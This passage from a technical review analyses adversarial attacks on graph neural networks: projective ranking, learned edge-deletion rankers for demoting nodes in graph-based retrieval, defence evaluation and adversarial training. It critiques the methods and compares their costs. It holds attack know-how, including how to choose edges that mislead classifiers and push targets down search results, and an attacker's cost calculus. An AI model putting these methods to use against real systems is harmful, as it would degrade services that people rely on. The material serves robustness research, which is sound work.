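Zhang and colleagues derive their training loss from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The attacker wants the changed graph Ĝ to reveal as much as possible about Y, a target prediction that gives the true class a probability of zero:

$$\mathrm{MI}(Y,\hat G)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\hat G)$$

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction is uncertain and zero when it is certain. They treat H(Y) as a constant, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term. If the scores are the probabilities of drawing each edge, this term is an average over all the graphs the attacker might draw, and there are far too many of those to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the average with a single run on the fractional graph, using Jensen's inequality:

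$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid G+\Delta G)\big]\ \le\ H\big(Y\mid G+\mathbb{E}[\Delta G]\big)$$

ΔG stands for the randomly drawn edges and 𝔼 for an average. If the inequality holds, lowering the entropy on the fractional graph also lowers an upper bound on the average entropy over real graphs.

The inequality requires H to be concave, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two inputs is at least the average of its values at those inputs. Entropy is a concave function of probabilities, but here the inputs are edges. A neural network maps the edges to probabilities, and this mapping need not preserve concavity.

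The inequality can fail even for a victim with two classes and one uncertain edge. Suppose the victim gives one class a probability of 0.5 without the edge, 0.99 with half an edge and 0.9999 with the whole edge. The entropies are 0.693, 0.056 and 0.001. If the edge has a 50% chance of being present, the average entropy over the graphs with and without it is 0.347, about six times the upper bound of 0.056 that the inequality gives. This victim behaves ordinarily, since its log-odds rise in proportion to the weight of the edge.

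Low entropy is the wrong goal for the attacker, because the victim's prediction also has low entropy when it is confidently correct. The loss that the scorer minimises avoids this problem by counting only the wrong classes, and it makes sense as an attack loss without the derivation.

With more than two classes, however, the loss favors spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes, because it sums their negative log-probabilities. A single strong wrong class is enough to fool the victim. Suppose the victim gives the true class 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The prediction is still right, and the loss is 2.41. If the probabilities are instead 0.35 for the true class and 0.60 and 0.05 for the wrong ones, the victim is wrong, but the loss is higher, at 3.51. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor the failed attack. This flaw should matter most on ENZYMES, which has six classes,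 yet projective ranking had its largest leads there, so the flaw may seldom make a difference in practice.

Even with a sound loss, a fractional graph may fool the victim when the rounded graph doesn't. Testing the attack with one whole edge after each round of training guards against this for k = 1, but not for larger budgets. To prevent this, CAMA-subgraph adds a term to the loss that pushes every weight towards 0 or 1.

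### Privileged access in place of a surrogate

Projective ranking needs no surrogate because the attacker works with the victim directly. Zhang and colleagues call it a white-box attack and assume that the attacker can read the victim's node embeddings and class probabilities. To train the scorer by ordinary gradient descent, the attacker also needs the derivative of the victim's probabilities with respect to each fractional edge. In practice, this means having the victim's weights or estimating the derivative from many queries. The victim must accept graphs with fractional edges too.

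After training, the attacker no longer needs the victim's probabilities or gradients, but still needs its embeddings for every new graph. RL-S2V needs far less access, since it trains on predicted classes alone and can then attack new graphs without any access to the victim. An attacker with a full copy of the victim could instead run PR-BCD on each graph, so the scorer is worth using only if it saves time.

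In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues call their attack transferable, meaning that one ranking can be used for several budgets. Most of this literature uses the word for flips that also fool other models. The scorer can't be applied directly to a different victim because it was trained on one model's embeddings, and another model's embeddings may differ in length and in what each number represents. The attacker can still choose edges on one model and try them on another, using the first as a surrogate.

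Wang and colleagues measured how much weaker a broadly similar attack, CAMA-subgraph, becomes when its flips are chosen on one model and used against another. On NCI1, flips chosen on a GCN lowered the accuracy of three other architectures by 25.8, 15.8 and 7.5 points. Running the attack directly on each architecture lowered accuracy by 54.4, 49.7 and 23.8 points.

### What the scorer costs to run

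For a new graph, the attacker runs the victim once, scores each missing edge and sorts the scores, so choosing more edges takes almost no extra time. But the number of scores grows with the square of the number of nodes. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs, while a graph like OGB-arXiv has billions. Training needs more memory than scoring a new graph, because it uses the victim's gradient for all the fractional edges at once. Applying the method to a large graph would therefore require a shortlist of candidates, like SGA's, or random blocks, like PR-BCD's.

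Zhang and colleagues argue that reusing a ranking greatly reduces the computation needed to adapt to a new budget, but the 2021 paper gives no running times for training or using the scorer. The design clearly saves training compared with RL-S2V, since one scorer replaces a separate policy for each budget. It is unclear whether it saves any computation over GradArgmax, which has no training to repeat.

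Wang and colleagues' timings suggest how large the difference could be. On MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, GradArgmax took 0.34 seconds against a GCN. ReWatt, a reinforcement-learning attack similar to RL-S2V that rewires edges, took 30.0 seconds, and CAMA-subgraph took 34.2. If training a scorer took about as long as ReWatt or CAMA-subgraph, it would save time only over many graphs. Even random flips took 0.37 seconds, so most of GradArgmax's time probably went to fixed overheads, which leaves little time to save on each molecule this small.

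Much of the training compute goes to running and differentiating the victim on fractional graphs. An attacker could instead delete real edges one at a time, measure the damage and train a ranker on those measurements. The retrieval rankers in the next section are trained this way.

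## Ranking edges for deletion in graph-based retrieval

Some search systems use a GNN to find the nodes of a graph that match a query. An attacker may want to push one node down the results instead of changing its predicted class. Two manuscripts hosted by a research group at Toronto Metropolitan University present rankers that choose which edges to delete for this purpose. These rankers learn from edge deletions whose effect the attacker has measured, whereas projective ranking trains its scorer through the victim's loss.

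### Loss of rank as a goal

*ROKSANA* (Hamidi Rad, Khosrojerdi and Bagheri, 2025) describes a toolkit for experiments with graph-based retrieval. A GNN computes an embedding for every node, and the system ranks the nodes by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. An attack that moves a target from third place to tenth demotes it by seven places. The usual measure of success, average rank demotion, is the mean demotion over all targets.

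Earlier attacks had similar aims. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) changed edges to damage embeddings learned from random walks. Bojchevski's slides on that work list making chosen pairs of nodes more or less similar as one possible goal.

Lowering a target node's similarity to a query doesn't always lower its rank. Suppose the target's similarity is 0.80, the next node's is 0.70, and fifty more nodes lie between 0.60 and 0.70. A deletion that lowers the target's similarity to 0.72 leaves its rank unchanged, while one that lowers it to 0.65 may move it down dozens of places. The deletion can also change the similarity of the node at the other end of the edge, which may be in the same ranked list.

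### Two manuscripts, two methods

The first manuscript, *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, is by Hosseini, Hamidi Rad, Morteza Zihayat and Ebrahim Bagheri. It is marked as submitted to the ACM Web Conference of April 2026, and Zihayat's laboratory lists it under that conference's proceedings. The second, *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, is an anonymous copy with no venue or date, though it cites work from 2025.

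Both attacks delete only edges that touch the target, and both train a model to predict the effect of each deletion. Hosseini and colleagues predict the drop in the target's similarity score from features of sampled neighbourhoods. The attack in the anonymous manuscript predicts the loss of rank from the embeddings and degrees of an edge's two ends, without sampling neighbourhoods.

### From measured deletions to a ranking

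Hosseini and colleagues' attacker trains the ranker as follows:

1. Measure the target's score J on the full graph. J is its average similarity to the queries that concern it.
2. Delete one of the target's edges, measure J again and restore the edge. Do this for each of its edges.
3. Sample several ego networks around the target. An ego network is a node together with others within a few steps of it. Each sample takes only a limited number of neighbours at each step, so the samples differ.
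4. For each sample, compute features of the target's edges that appear in it, and pair them with the measured drops.
5. Fit a model that predicts the drop from the features, by minimising the squared error over all targets.

The label for edge e is

$$\hat S(e)=\max\big(0,\;J(G)-J(G\setminus e)\big)$$

where G∖e is the graph without that edge. To attack a target, the attacker samples new ego networks, averages the model's predictions for each edge over the samples that contain it, and deletes the edges with the highest averages.

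The introduction to Hosseini and colleagues' manuscript describes a different step 2, in which the attacker deletes edges inside each ego network and measures the effect there. They probably ran the full-graph version, because the formula uses the full graph and the cost analysis counts one measurement per edge rather than one per edge per sample. They don't specify the edge features, the type of model or the number of samples.

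In an invented example, a target t has five neighbours and a score of 0.80. Each ego network includes up to four of these neighbours. The table shows the measurements, then what a trained model might predict for the same edges in three samples.

| Edge | Score without it | Drop | Label | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t–a | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
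| t–b | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| t–c | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | – | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| t–d | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| t–e | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | – | 0.02 |

The final order is a, c, b, e, d. With a budget of two, the attacker deletes t–a and t–c, although t–a and t–b would be the better choice according to the measurements. With a budget of four, the attacker also deletes t–b and t–e, even though deleting t–e by itself would raise the target's score. The labels don't show this because a deletion that raises the score and one that leaves it unchanged are both labelled zero. The model's output can't be negative either, so the attack tends to use its whole budget even when stopping early would do more harm.

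In *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, the training loss compares edges in pairs. If deleting edge i costs the target more places than deleting edge j, and the model scores them ŝᵢ and ŝⱼ, the pair adds

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)}\big)$$

to the loss. This is 0.31 if the model puts edge i ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it puts edge i behind by 1. The attacker needs only the order of the edges, so a loss on pairs is a sensible choice. But it penalises confusing a loss of 100 places with a loss of two no more than confusing two places with one, and the first mistake costs the attacker far more.

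### How many places the targets lost

Hosseini and colleagues tested their ranker on PubMed, Amazon-Photo (7,650 products) and CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with 19,793 papers. The retrieval models were EPAGCL and GCA, which train a GNN's embeddings without class labels by making each node's embeddings similar across altered copies of the graph.

Random deletion, the degree rule and the PageRank rule need no training. The degree rule cuts edges to neighbours with few edges, and the PageRank rule cuts edges to the neighbours that a random walk from the target visits most. The link-prediction attack trains a model to estimate how likely each edge is and cuts the least likely. Nettack trains a surrogate model, VIKING uses gradients from inside the model, and NAG-R follows gradients over the whole adjacency matrix. The table gives the average number of places the targets lost after one deletion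 and after five. A negative number means they moved up the list.

| Attack | PubMed: EPAGCL | GCA | Amazon-Photo: EPAGCL | GCA | CoraFull: EPAGCL | GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 / 13.7 | −2.6 / −14.4 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 | 1.4 / 4.3 |
| Degree | 14.6 / 27.6 | 10.6 / 25.0 | 3.8 / 8.8 | 2.1 / 7.5 | 4.9 / 10.9 | 2.8 / 13.2 |
| PageRank | 13.5 / 21.1 | 8.5 / 18.3 | 3.0 / 6.2 | 2.2 / 6.5 | 4.9 / 9.4 | 1.7 / 12.8 |
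| Link prediction | 4.8 / 4.8 | −2.6 / −39.9 | −1.2 / −5.7 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 1.1 / 3.7 | 0.2 / 5.1 |
| VIKING | 2.1 / 15.4 | −2.8 / −13.0 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 2.9 | 0.7 / 4.9 |
| NAG-R | over 4 days | 7.8 / 23.0 | 0.2 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 6.6 | over 4 days | over 4 days |
| Nettack | 1.9 / 14.1 | −6.0 / −30.1 | 0.0 / 2.9 | −0.4 / −0.5 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 3.7 / 18.0 |
| Ego-network ranker | 23.3 / 76.8 | 37.8 / 81.1 | 5.7 / 15.3 | 5.2 / 12.8 | 5.9 / 17.0 | 11.4 / 28.3 |

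The ranker did best in all 30 published comparisons, which also cover budgets of two, three and four. Among the gradient and surrogate attacks, Nettack on CoraFull with GCA came closest in relative terms, at 18.0 places against the ranker's 28.3.

These baselines were built for other goals. Nettack targets a node's predicted class and can add edges, and Hosseini and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to a deletion-only task. *VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) aimed to make embeddings worse for node classification and link prediction. A fairer baseline would differentiate the target's similarity to the query with respect to each of the target's edges, which takes one backward pass through the retrieval model. Neither manuscript tests that attack, so it is unknown how the rankers compare with a gradient attack aimed at rank.

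The link prediction results show that deleting edges can help a target. Unlikely edges often join nodes of different classes, so cutting them makes the neighbourhood more uniform, much as some defences do. On PubMed with GCA, this moved targets up by 40 places on average. An attacker might do better by cutting the most likely edges, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't test this.

On PubMed with EPAGCL, the first deletion moved the targets down 23.3 places and the fifth only another 10.6, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the ranker's deletions reinforce each other. Like projective ranking, the ranker adds up separate predictions, so it can't look for deletions that work well together.

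The large gaps at a budget of five are harder to explain. The average PubMed node has 4.5 edges, so five deletions can isolate many nodes. Any two attacks that cut all of a target's edges leave the same graph and should lower the target's rank by the same number of places. The gap of 49 places between the ranker and the degree rule would then have to come mostly from targets with more than five edges, or from rules that deleted fewer than five edges. Hosseini and colleagues don't say how many targets they attacked or how they chose them.

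They also give no running times apart from the four-day limit that NAG-R exceeded. They attribute the timeout to NAG-R's tables of N² entries, but PubMed and CoraFull have almost the same number of nodes, and NAG-R finished on PubMed with GCA. CoraFull's larger number of features per node (8,710, versus 500 in PubMed) may have contributed.

*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* reports no running times and shows loss of rank only in plots. Its ranker consistently outperforms random deletion, degree, PageRank and VIKING on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Its lead is small on Cora with a GCN, where the plot's scale runs only from about 4 to 5 places. The two rankers have never been compared with each other.

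### How well degree and PageRank predict harm

Neither manuscript reports a correlation between the harm done by deleting an edge and the neighbour's degree or PageRank. The anonymous manuscript instead states a theorem that, for a fixed target, no monotonic function of the degrees of an edge's endpoints is proportional to the loss of rank for every edge. It argues that the change in the target's embedding also depends on features and on longer paths through the graph.

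The "Non-Correlation" theorem is true but proves little about prediction, because a rule can fail to be proportional and still put the edges in roughly the right order. The theorem's heading is a much stronger claim than its statement. The manuscript extends the conclusion to PageRank on the grounds that PageRank captures only first-order connections, but PageRank follows random walks of any length.

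The next table gives the percentage of targets that each attack demoted in the experiments from *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*.

| Attack | GCN: Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | GraphSAGE: Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 38 | 61 | 67 | 36 | 57 | 70 |
| PageRank | 38 | 58 | 71 | 36 | 52 | 73 |
| VIKING | 29 | 47 | 61 | 29 | 43 | 65 |
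| Pairwise ranker | 60 | 81 | 79 | 53 | 85 | 81 |

PageRank came within 8 points of the ranker on PubMed. On Cora, the ranker failed to demote 40% of targets with a GCN and 47% with GraphSAGE. Nobody measured how many of those targets the best possible deletion could have demoted, so it isn't clear how much the ranker could be improved.

In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the degree rule caused 31% to 64% as much loss of rank as the ranker at a budget of five, and it beat random deletion in every case. It also beat Nettack except on CoraFull with GCA. These results fit the way the GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. Degree is therefore a useful predictor of harm, but clearly a weaker one than measuring the effect of deletions.

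### Who supplies the labels

Both manuscripts call their attacks black-box because the attacker never sees the model's weights. But Hosseini and colleagues assume the attacker can observe J for any changed graph. To do so, an outsider would have to submit altered graphs or try each deletion in the live graph, as with EvA. The system must also return similarity scores, not just an ordered list. The pairwise ranker can take its labels from an ordered list, but it needs the embeddings as input.

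A target with d edges takes d + 1 measurements. For an average node, that is 5.5 measurements on PubMed, 7.4 on CoraFull and 32 on Amazon-Photo, while EvA makes half a million evaluations. Each measurement may involve several queries, since J is an average over queries, but Hosseini and colleagues don't say how many.

With so few measurements to make, the attacker may not need a model. After measuring all of a target's edges, the attacker can delete those with the largest drops. Measuring again after each deletion accounts for how deletions interact, and takes 41 evaluations for a target with ten edges and a budget of five. The ranker saves measurements only on targets it wasn't trained on, so whether it saves more work than its training takes depends on how many of those targets there are. Hosseini and colleagues don't say whether they trained and attacked on separate targets, and neither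 manuscript includes direct measurement as a baseline.

The time needed for one measurement depends on whether the retrieval model is retrained. Deleting each of PubMed's 44,324 edges in turn would provide labels for every node, because one run of the model gives new scores for both ends of the deleted edge. This would take about seven minutes at 10 milliseconds per run, but 31 days if every deletion required training a new model for a minute. Hosseini and colleagues describe their attack as poisoning but say it needs no retraining, so they presumably measured the drops with fixed weights. The sample code in Hamidi Rad and colleagues' toolkit trains a new GCN on the changed graph before comparing the rankings. A new model starts from new random weights, which can shift a node by a few places even if no edge has changed. On Cora, where whole attacks lower targets by only four or five places,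 that noise could hide the effect of a single edge.

Hosseini and colleagues state that their ranker's training time depends on the size of the graph only through local quantities. This is true of sampling and fitting, but each measurement of J runs on the full graph.

Measuring the drops inside an ego network would take less computation, and could be exact if the weights are fixed. For a two-layer GCN, a complete two-step neighbourhood with the true degrees gives the target the same embedding as the full graph, but sampling the neighbourhood changes the embedding. If a neighbour has 40 edges and the sample keeps four, a plain average gives the neighbour's own features a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/41, which changes the measured effect of cutting that neighbour off. Even a complete neighbourhood isn't enough to compute the target's rank, which also depends on the scores of nodes elsewhere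 in the graph.

This error doesn't arise if the labels come from the full graph, as in the formula, but then the samples don't serve the purpose that Hosseini and colleagues describe. They argue that an edge's effect varies with its surroundings, but with full-graph labels they train the model to predict the same drop for an edge in every sample. The differences between samples are then just noise, which averaging at attack time reduces. A model that processed the whole neighbourhood once might do as well with less computation, but Hosseini and colleagues report no test of the ranker with a single sample or with the full neighbourhood.

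## When a weaker but cheaper attack is enough

A weak attack is enough to show that a model can be fooled, as long as it succeeds. Anyone testing a defence needs a stronger attack, because a defence that stops a weak attack might still fail against a better one.

### Testing a defence

The accuracy a model keeps under attack is an upper bound on its robustness, since another attack could lower it further. A weak attack gives a loose bound, which can make a poor defence look good.

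In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues measured how much published evaluations overstated the robustness of defences. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 defences into categories and chose seven to attack. Most researchers had tested such defences with edge flips chosen on an ordinary GCN, but Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks tailored to each defence. These lowered the measured robustness by 40% on average, and against global attacks almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN.

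For global attacks, they measure robustness over a range of budgets. They plot accuracy against budget, using the most damaging attack found at each budget, and take the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. They stop where the two meet, because beyond that point the user would do better to discard the graph.

One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. Nettack does poorly against it because the simplification filters out many of the edges Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each candidate edge would survive the simplification and built these estimates into their attack. On Cora-ML, their attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24% while changing at most 2% of the edges.

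Attacks that need little compute are useful for developing strong ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues started with a version of FGA that computes a single gradient, and moved on to PGD once the idea worked. They took three days to develop their first working attack on SVD-GCN, and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Most of their experiments run within a few hours, so developing an attack can easily take longer than running it. For single targets on these small graphs, the best attack was usually a greedy search that tried every possible flip.

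"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" provides a collection of graphs altered by its attacks as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on even one of these graphs isn't robust, and researchers can show this without designing a new attack. Passing the test means little. For example, the defence SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made to defeat it.

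The strongest practical attack also changes over time. EvA (Akhondzadeh et al., 2025) needs no gradients, so a tester can run it on a defended model without finding a differentiable substitute for parts of the defence. This could replace some of the tester's work with computing time.

In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard misclassified only about 5% of targets after one flip on the homophilous graphs. But the benchmark can't establish whether a defence is robust, because it leaves out attacks designed around a particular defence. Ngo and colleagues did run PR-BCD directly on defended models, and found little difference from running it on a surrogate.

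But a standard search on the defended model may not be adaptive enough. GNNGuard filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, and the edges it removes may provide no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues turn such filters off during the search and back on for the final test. Their strongest attacks on GNNGuard also deleted unusually many edges, which a filter can't restore.

### Showing that a model is fragile

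One success is enough to show that a model can be fooled, if the budget is plausible and the flips don't change the node's true class. In a poisoning test, the tester should also retrain the model on the clean graph a few times, because a retrained model may misclassify a borderline node even without an attack.

Even the weakest attack in the benchmark can provide such an example quickly. On OGB-arXiv, one flip by L1D-RND misled a GCN on 16% of targets, so a tester trying one target after another would need about six on average, which would take 0.8 seconds. SGA succeeded on 37% and would need fewer than three targets, but it must first train its surrogate, so its first success would take about 5 seconds. Nettack would need 21 minutes for each target.

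A short run of failures is weak evidence, even about how well L1D-RND works. If the attack succeeds on 16% of targets, it will still fail on ten in a row 17% of the time.

The weaker attack gives only a minimum for how many nodes are fragile. It shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's targets are vulnerable to one flip, and SGA raises that minimum to 37%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a defence that exposes a model to attacked graphs while it learns. The defender tries to solve

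$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big)$$

where A′ can be any changed graph within the budget. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed graph. The model is then different, so the next step needs a new attack.

If every training step includes an attack with k rounds of gradient ascent, and each round takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about k + 1 times as long. With 300 training steps and 20 rounds per attack, the defender runs 6,000 extra rounds. EvA at its full settings would need 154 million evaluations of the model. Running Nettack on Cora's 140 labelled nodes at every step would take more than four hours, for a GCN that otherwise trains in a second or two.

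In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) trained with PR-BCD and with LRBCD, a version that also limits the edge flips at each node, usually to half the node's degree. LRBCD sorts the candidate flips by value and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes. The sorting adds little time, so the two attacks need about the same amount of compute.

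The table gives accuracy on Citeseer without an attack and under each attack at a 25% budget. GPRGNN first processes each node's own features, then learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Model | Attack used in training | No attack | LRBCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | LRBCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GCN | PR-BCD | 72.0 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
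| GAT | none | 68.4 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| GAT | LRBCD | 72.8 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| GAT | PR-BCD | 73.1 | 55.6 | 59.8 |
| GPRGNN | none | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | LRBCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 15 to 19 points, while the choice of training attack changed it by only 2 to 3. Training with the less restricted attack helped GAT more, but the GCN did better against both attacks after training with LRBCD, the more restricted attack. These are averages over three splits with standard errors of several points, so the small differences are uncertain.

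Two of GAT's results also show that defences are hard to test. PR-BCD can make any change that LRBCD can, yet it did less damage to GAT both without adversarial training and after training with PR-BCD. It probably missed better attacks, so the accuracy of 59.8% overstates that model's robustness.

An attack used in training can be too permissive. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore the edges almost entirely when the training attack had no limit on edge flips per node. This made it very robust to edge flips, but it no longer benefited from the graph. With the limit, it continued to use the edges.

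How researchers evaluate adversarial training can matter more than the attack they train with. Gosch and colleagues found that earlier gains came mostly from self-training, in which a first model guesses labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from them. Without it, adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model can memorise predictions made on the clean graph. The results in the table avoid this problem because the training graph didn't contain the test nodes.

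To produce the changed graph faster, *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the gradient search with a generator, a second network that learns to produce harmful changes while the GNN learns to resist them. This avoids repeated rounds of gradient ascent, but the generator needs training too. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) instead adds a term to the attack's objective. The term's gradient is difficult to compute, which makes the search harder.

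For changes to features, a formula can replace the search. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, consider a GCN without its non-linear steps and ask which feature change of a given total size moves its outputs furthest. The answer is

$$\Delta X=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|\sqrt{d}\|}\;w_1^{\top}$$

where γ sets the size of the change, √d lists the square roots of the node degrees (counting self-links), and w₁ is the combination of features that the model's weights amplify most. A node with 17 neighbours receives three times as much change as a node with one. During training the degrees stay the same, so the defender only has to update w₁.

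Mafi and colleagues report that, on Cora and Citeseer, training with this attack recovers a substantial part of the accuracy lost to it. That result doesn't establish robustness to other attacks. The formula doesn't apply to edge flips, which change the adjacency matrix instead of the features.

### Screening many nodes

A defender may want to find the vulnerable nodes in a large graph to protect them. The table extrapolates the benchmark's search times for one flip on OGB-arXiv, excluding surrogate training. It treats the published times as per target, which fits the totals for fifty targets on Cora.

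| Attack | One target | 1,000 targets | All 169,343 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.13 s | 2 minutes | 6 hours |
| SGA | 0.52 s | 9 minutes | 1 day |
| PR-BCD | 13.3 s | 3.7 hours | 26 days |
| GOttack | 615 s | 7 days | 3.3 years |
| Nettack | 1,256 s | 15 days | 6.7 years |

To compare fast, weak attacks with slower, stronger ones, one can divide the average time per target by the success rate q:

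$$\text{seconds per success}=\frac{P/T+s}{q}$$

For L1D-RND this is 0.13/0.16, or about 0.8 seconds. For SGA it is 0.60/0.367, or about 1.6 seconds, including the 0.08 seconds added to each target by spreading 3.9 seconds of surrogate training over fifty targets. L1D-RND's time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23 seconds, and if its true average were twice as long, the two results would be about equal.

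Seconds per success is a useful measure when there is an unlimited supply of equally good targets, but a defender has a fixed list of nodes to screen. L1D-RND's lower time per success therefore doesn't make it the better screening method. On 1,000 targets, it would find about 160 vulnerable nodes in 130 seconds, while SGA would find 367 in about 525 seconds, so L1D-RND would miss at least 56% of the nodes that SGA can break.

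A tester could also run the cheap attack first and use the stronger one only on the nodes that survive. If the cheap attack takes c seconds per target, this saves time only when

$$\frac{c}{q}<s$$

where q is the cheap attack's success rate and s is the stronger attack's time per target. Running L1D-RND before SGA would lose time, because 0.8 is more than 0.52. Running it before PR-BCD would save about 15%.

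The defender can estimate how many nodes are vulnerable by attacking a random sample. With 500 nodes and a success rate near 37%, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, and SGA would take less than five minutes. Running L1D-RND on the whole graph would remove the sampling error, but it would still miss the nodes that only a stronger attack can break.

### When a learned ranker pays off

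A ranker saves time if the number of targets exceeds

$$T^{*}=\frac{P_{\text{ranker}}-P_{\text{search}}}{s_{\text{search}}-s_{\text{ranker}}}$$

which is its extra preparation time divided by the time it saves on each target. Suppose training a ranker takes 20 minutes and applying it takes 0.02 seconds per target. The alternative trains a surrogate in 2 seconds and then searches for 0.5 seconds per target. The ranker needs 1,198 extra seconds of preparation and saves 0.48 seconds per target, so it pays off after about 2,500 targets, nearly as many as there are nodes in Cora. Against a search that takes 20 seconds per target, it would pay off after 60.

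This calculation assumes equal success rates. If the ranker succeeds on 30% of targets and the half-second search on 40%, the ranker takes less time per success only if there are more than about 3,400 targets. If the attacker has to retrain the ranker whenever the victim model changes, there must be that many targets between changes for it to save time per success.

### Using more flips to save time

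A weak attack can sometimes match a strong one if it makes more flips. On OGB-arXiv, L1D-RND misled the GCN on 36% of targets with three flips each, about the same as SGA with one. If L1D-RND's running time grows in proportion to the number of flips, three flips take about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 for SGA, so the two extra flips per target would save about 0.2 seconds.

L1D-RND gains little from more than three flips. Its success rate stayed between 36% and 38% with three, four or five flips, while SGA reached 49% with two. Against GraphSAGE, L1D-RND never exceeded 35%, while SGA reached 41% with a single flip.

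Limiting how many edges an attacker can change at each node leaves even less room for this exchange. If the limit is half the node's edge count, three flips require a target with at least six edges. Gosch and colleagues note that most Cora-ML nodes have fewer than three edges, so the attacker can flip at most one edge at those nodes. On OGB-arXiv they set the limit at a quarter of the edge count, so three flips require a target with at least twelve edges.

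In earlier work with artificially generated graphs, a node's true class usually changed when an attack changed more edges than the node had, so the victim model's new prediction may not be an error.

A global attacker faces a similar limit. On Cora, the test of degrees and clustering detected Structack once the attack changed 1% of the edges, so an attacker who had to change more edges to make up for a weak method would be easier to catch.

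### What a real attacker has to spend

One could argue that these demands concern researchers, and that an attack that needs little computation is realistic because real attackers have little computing power or inside knowledge. The argument about knowledge is reasonable, and Mujkanovic and colleagues also consider transferred attacks relevant to security because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data.

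Saving computing time is a weaker reason to choose the cheaper attack. Suppose a graphics card costs $2 an hour and each changed edge costs $1 in labour or fake accounts. Nettack's 21 minutes on one OGB-arXiv target would then cost 70 cents, and SGA's half-second search would cost a small fraction of a cent. Nettack would be worth the extra money if it needed just one fewer edge than SGA.

For this attacker, edges changed per success is a better measure than seconds. With one flip per target, L1D-RND changes about 6.3 edges per success and SGA changes 2.7. With three flips, L1D-RND changes 8.3. The benchmark restores the graph after every attempt, but a real attacker's failed changes stay in the network, where someone may notice them.

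An attacker who can't obtain labels can't train SGA's surrogate in the usual way, so they may have to use a simple rule such as L1D-RND even if they have plenty of computing time.
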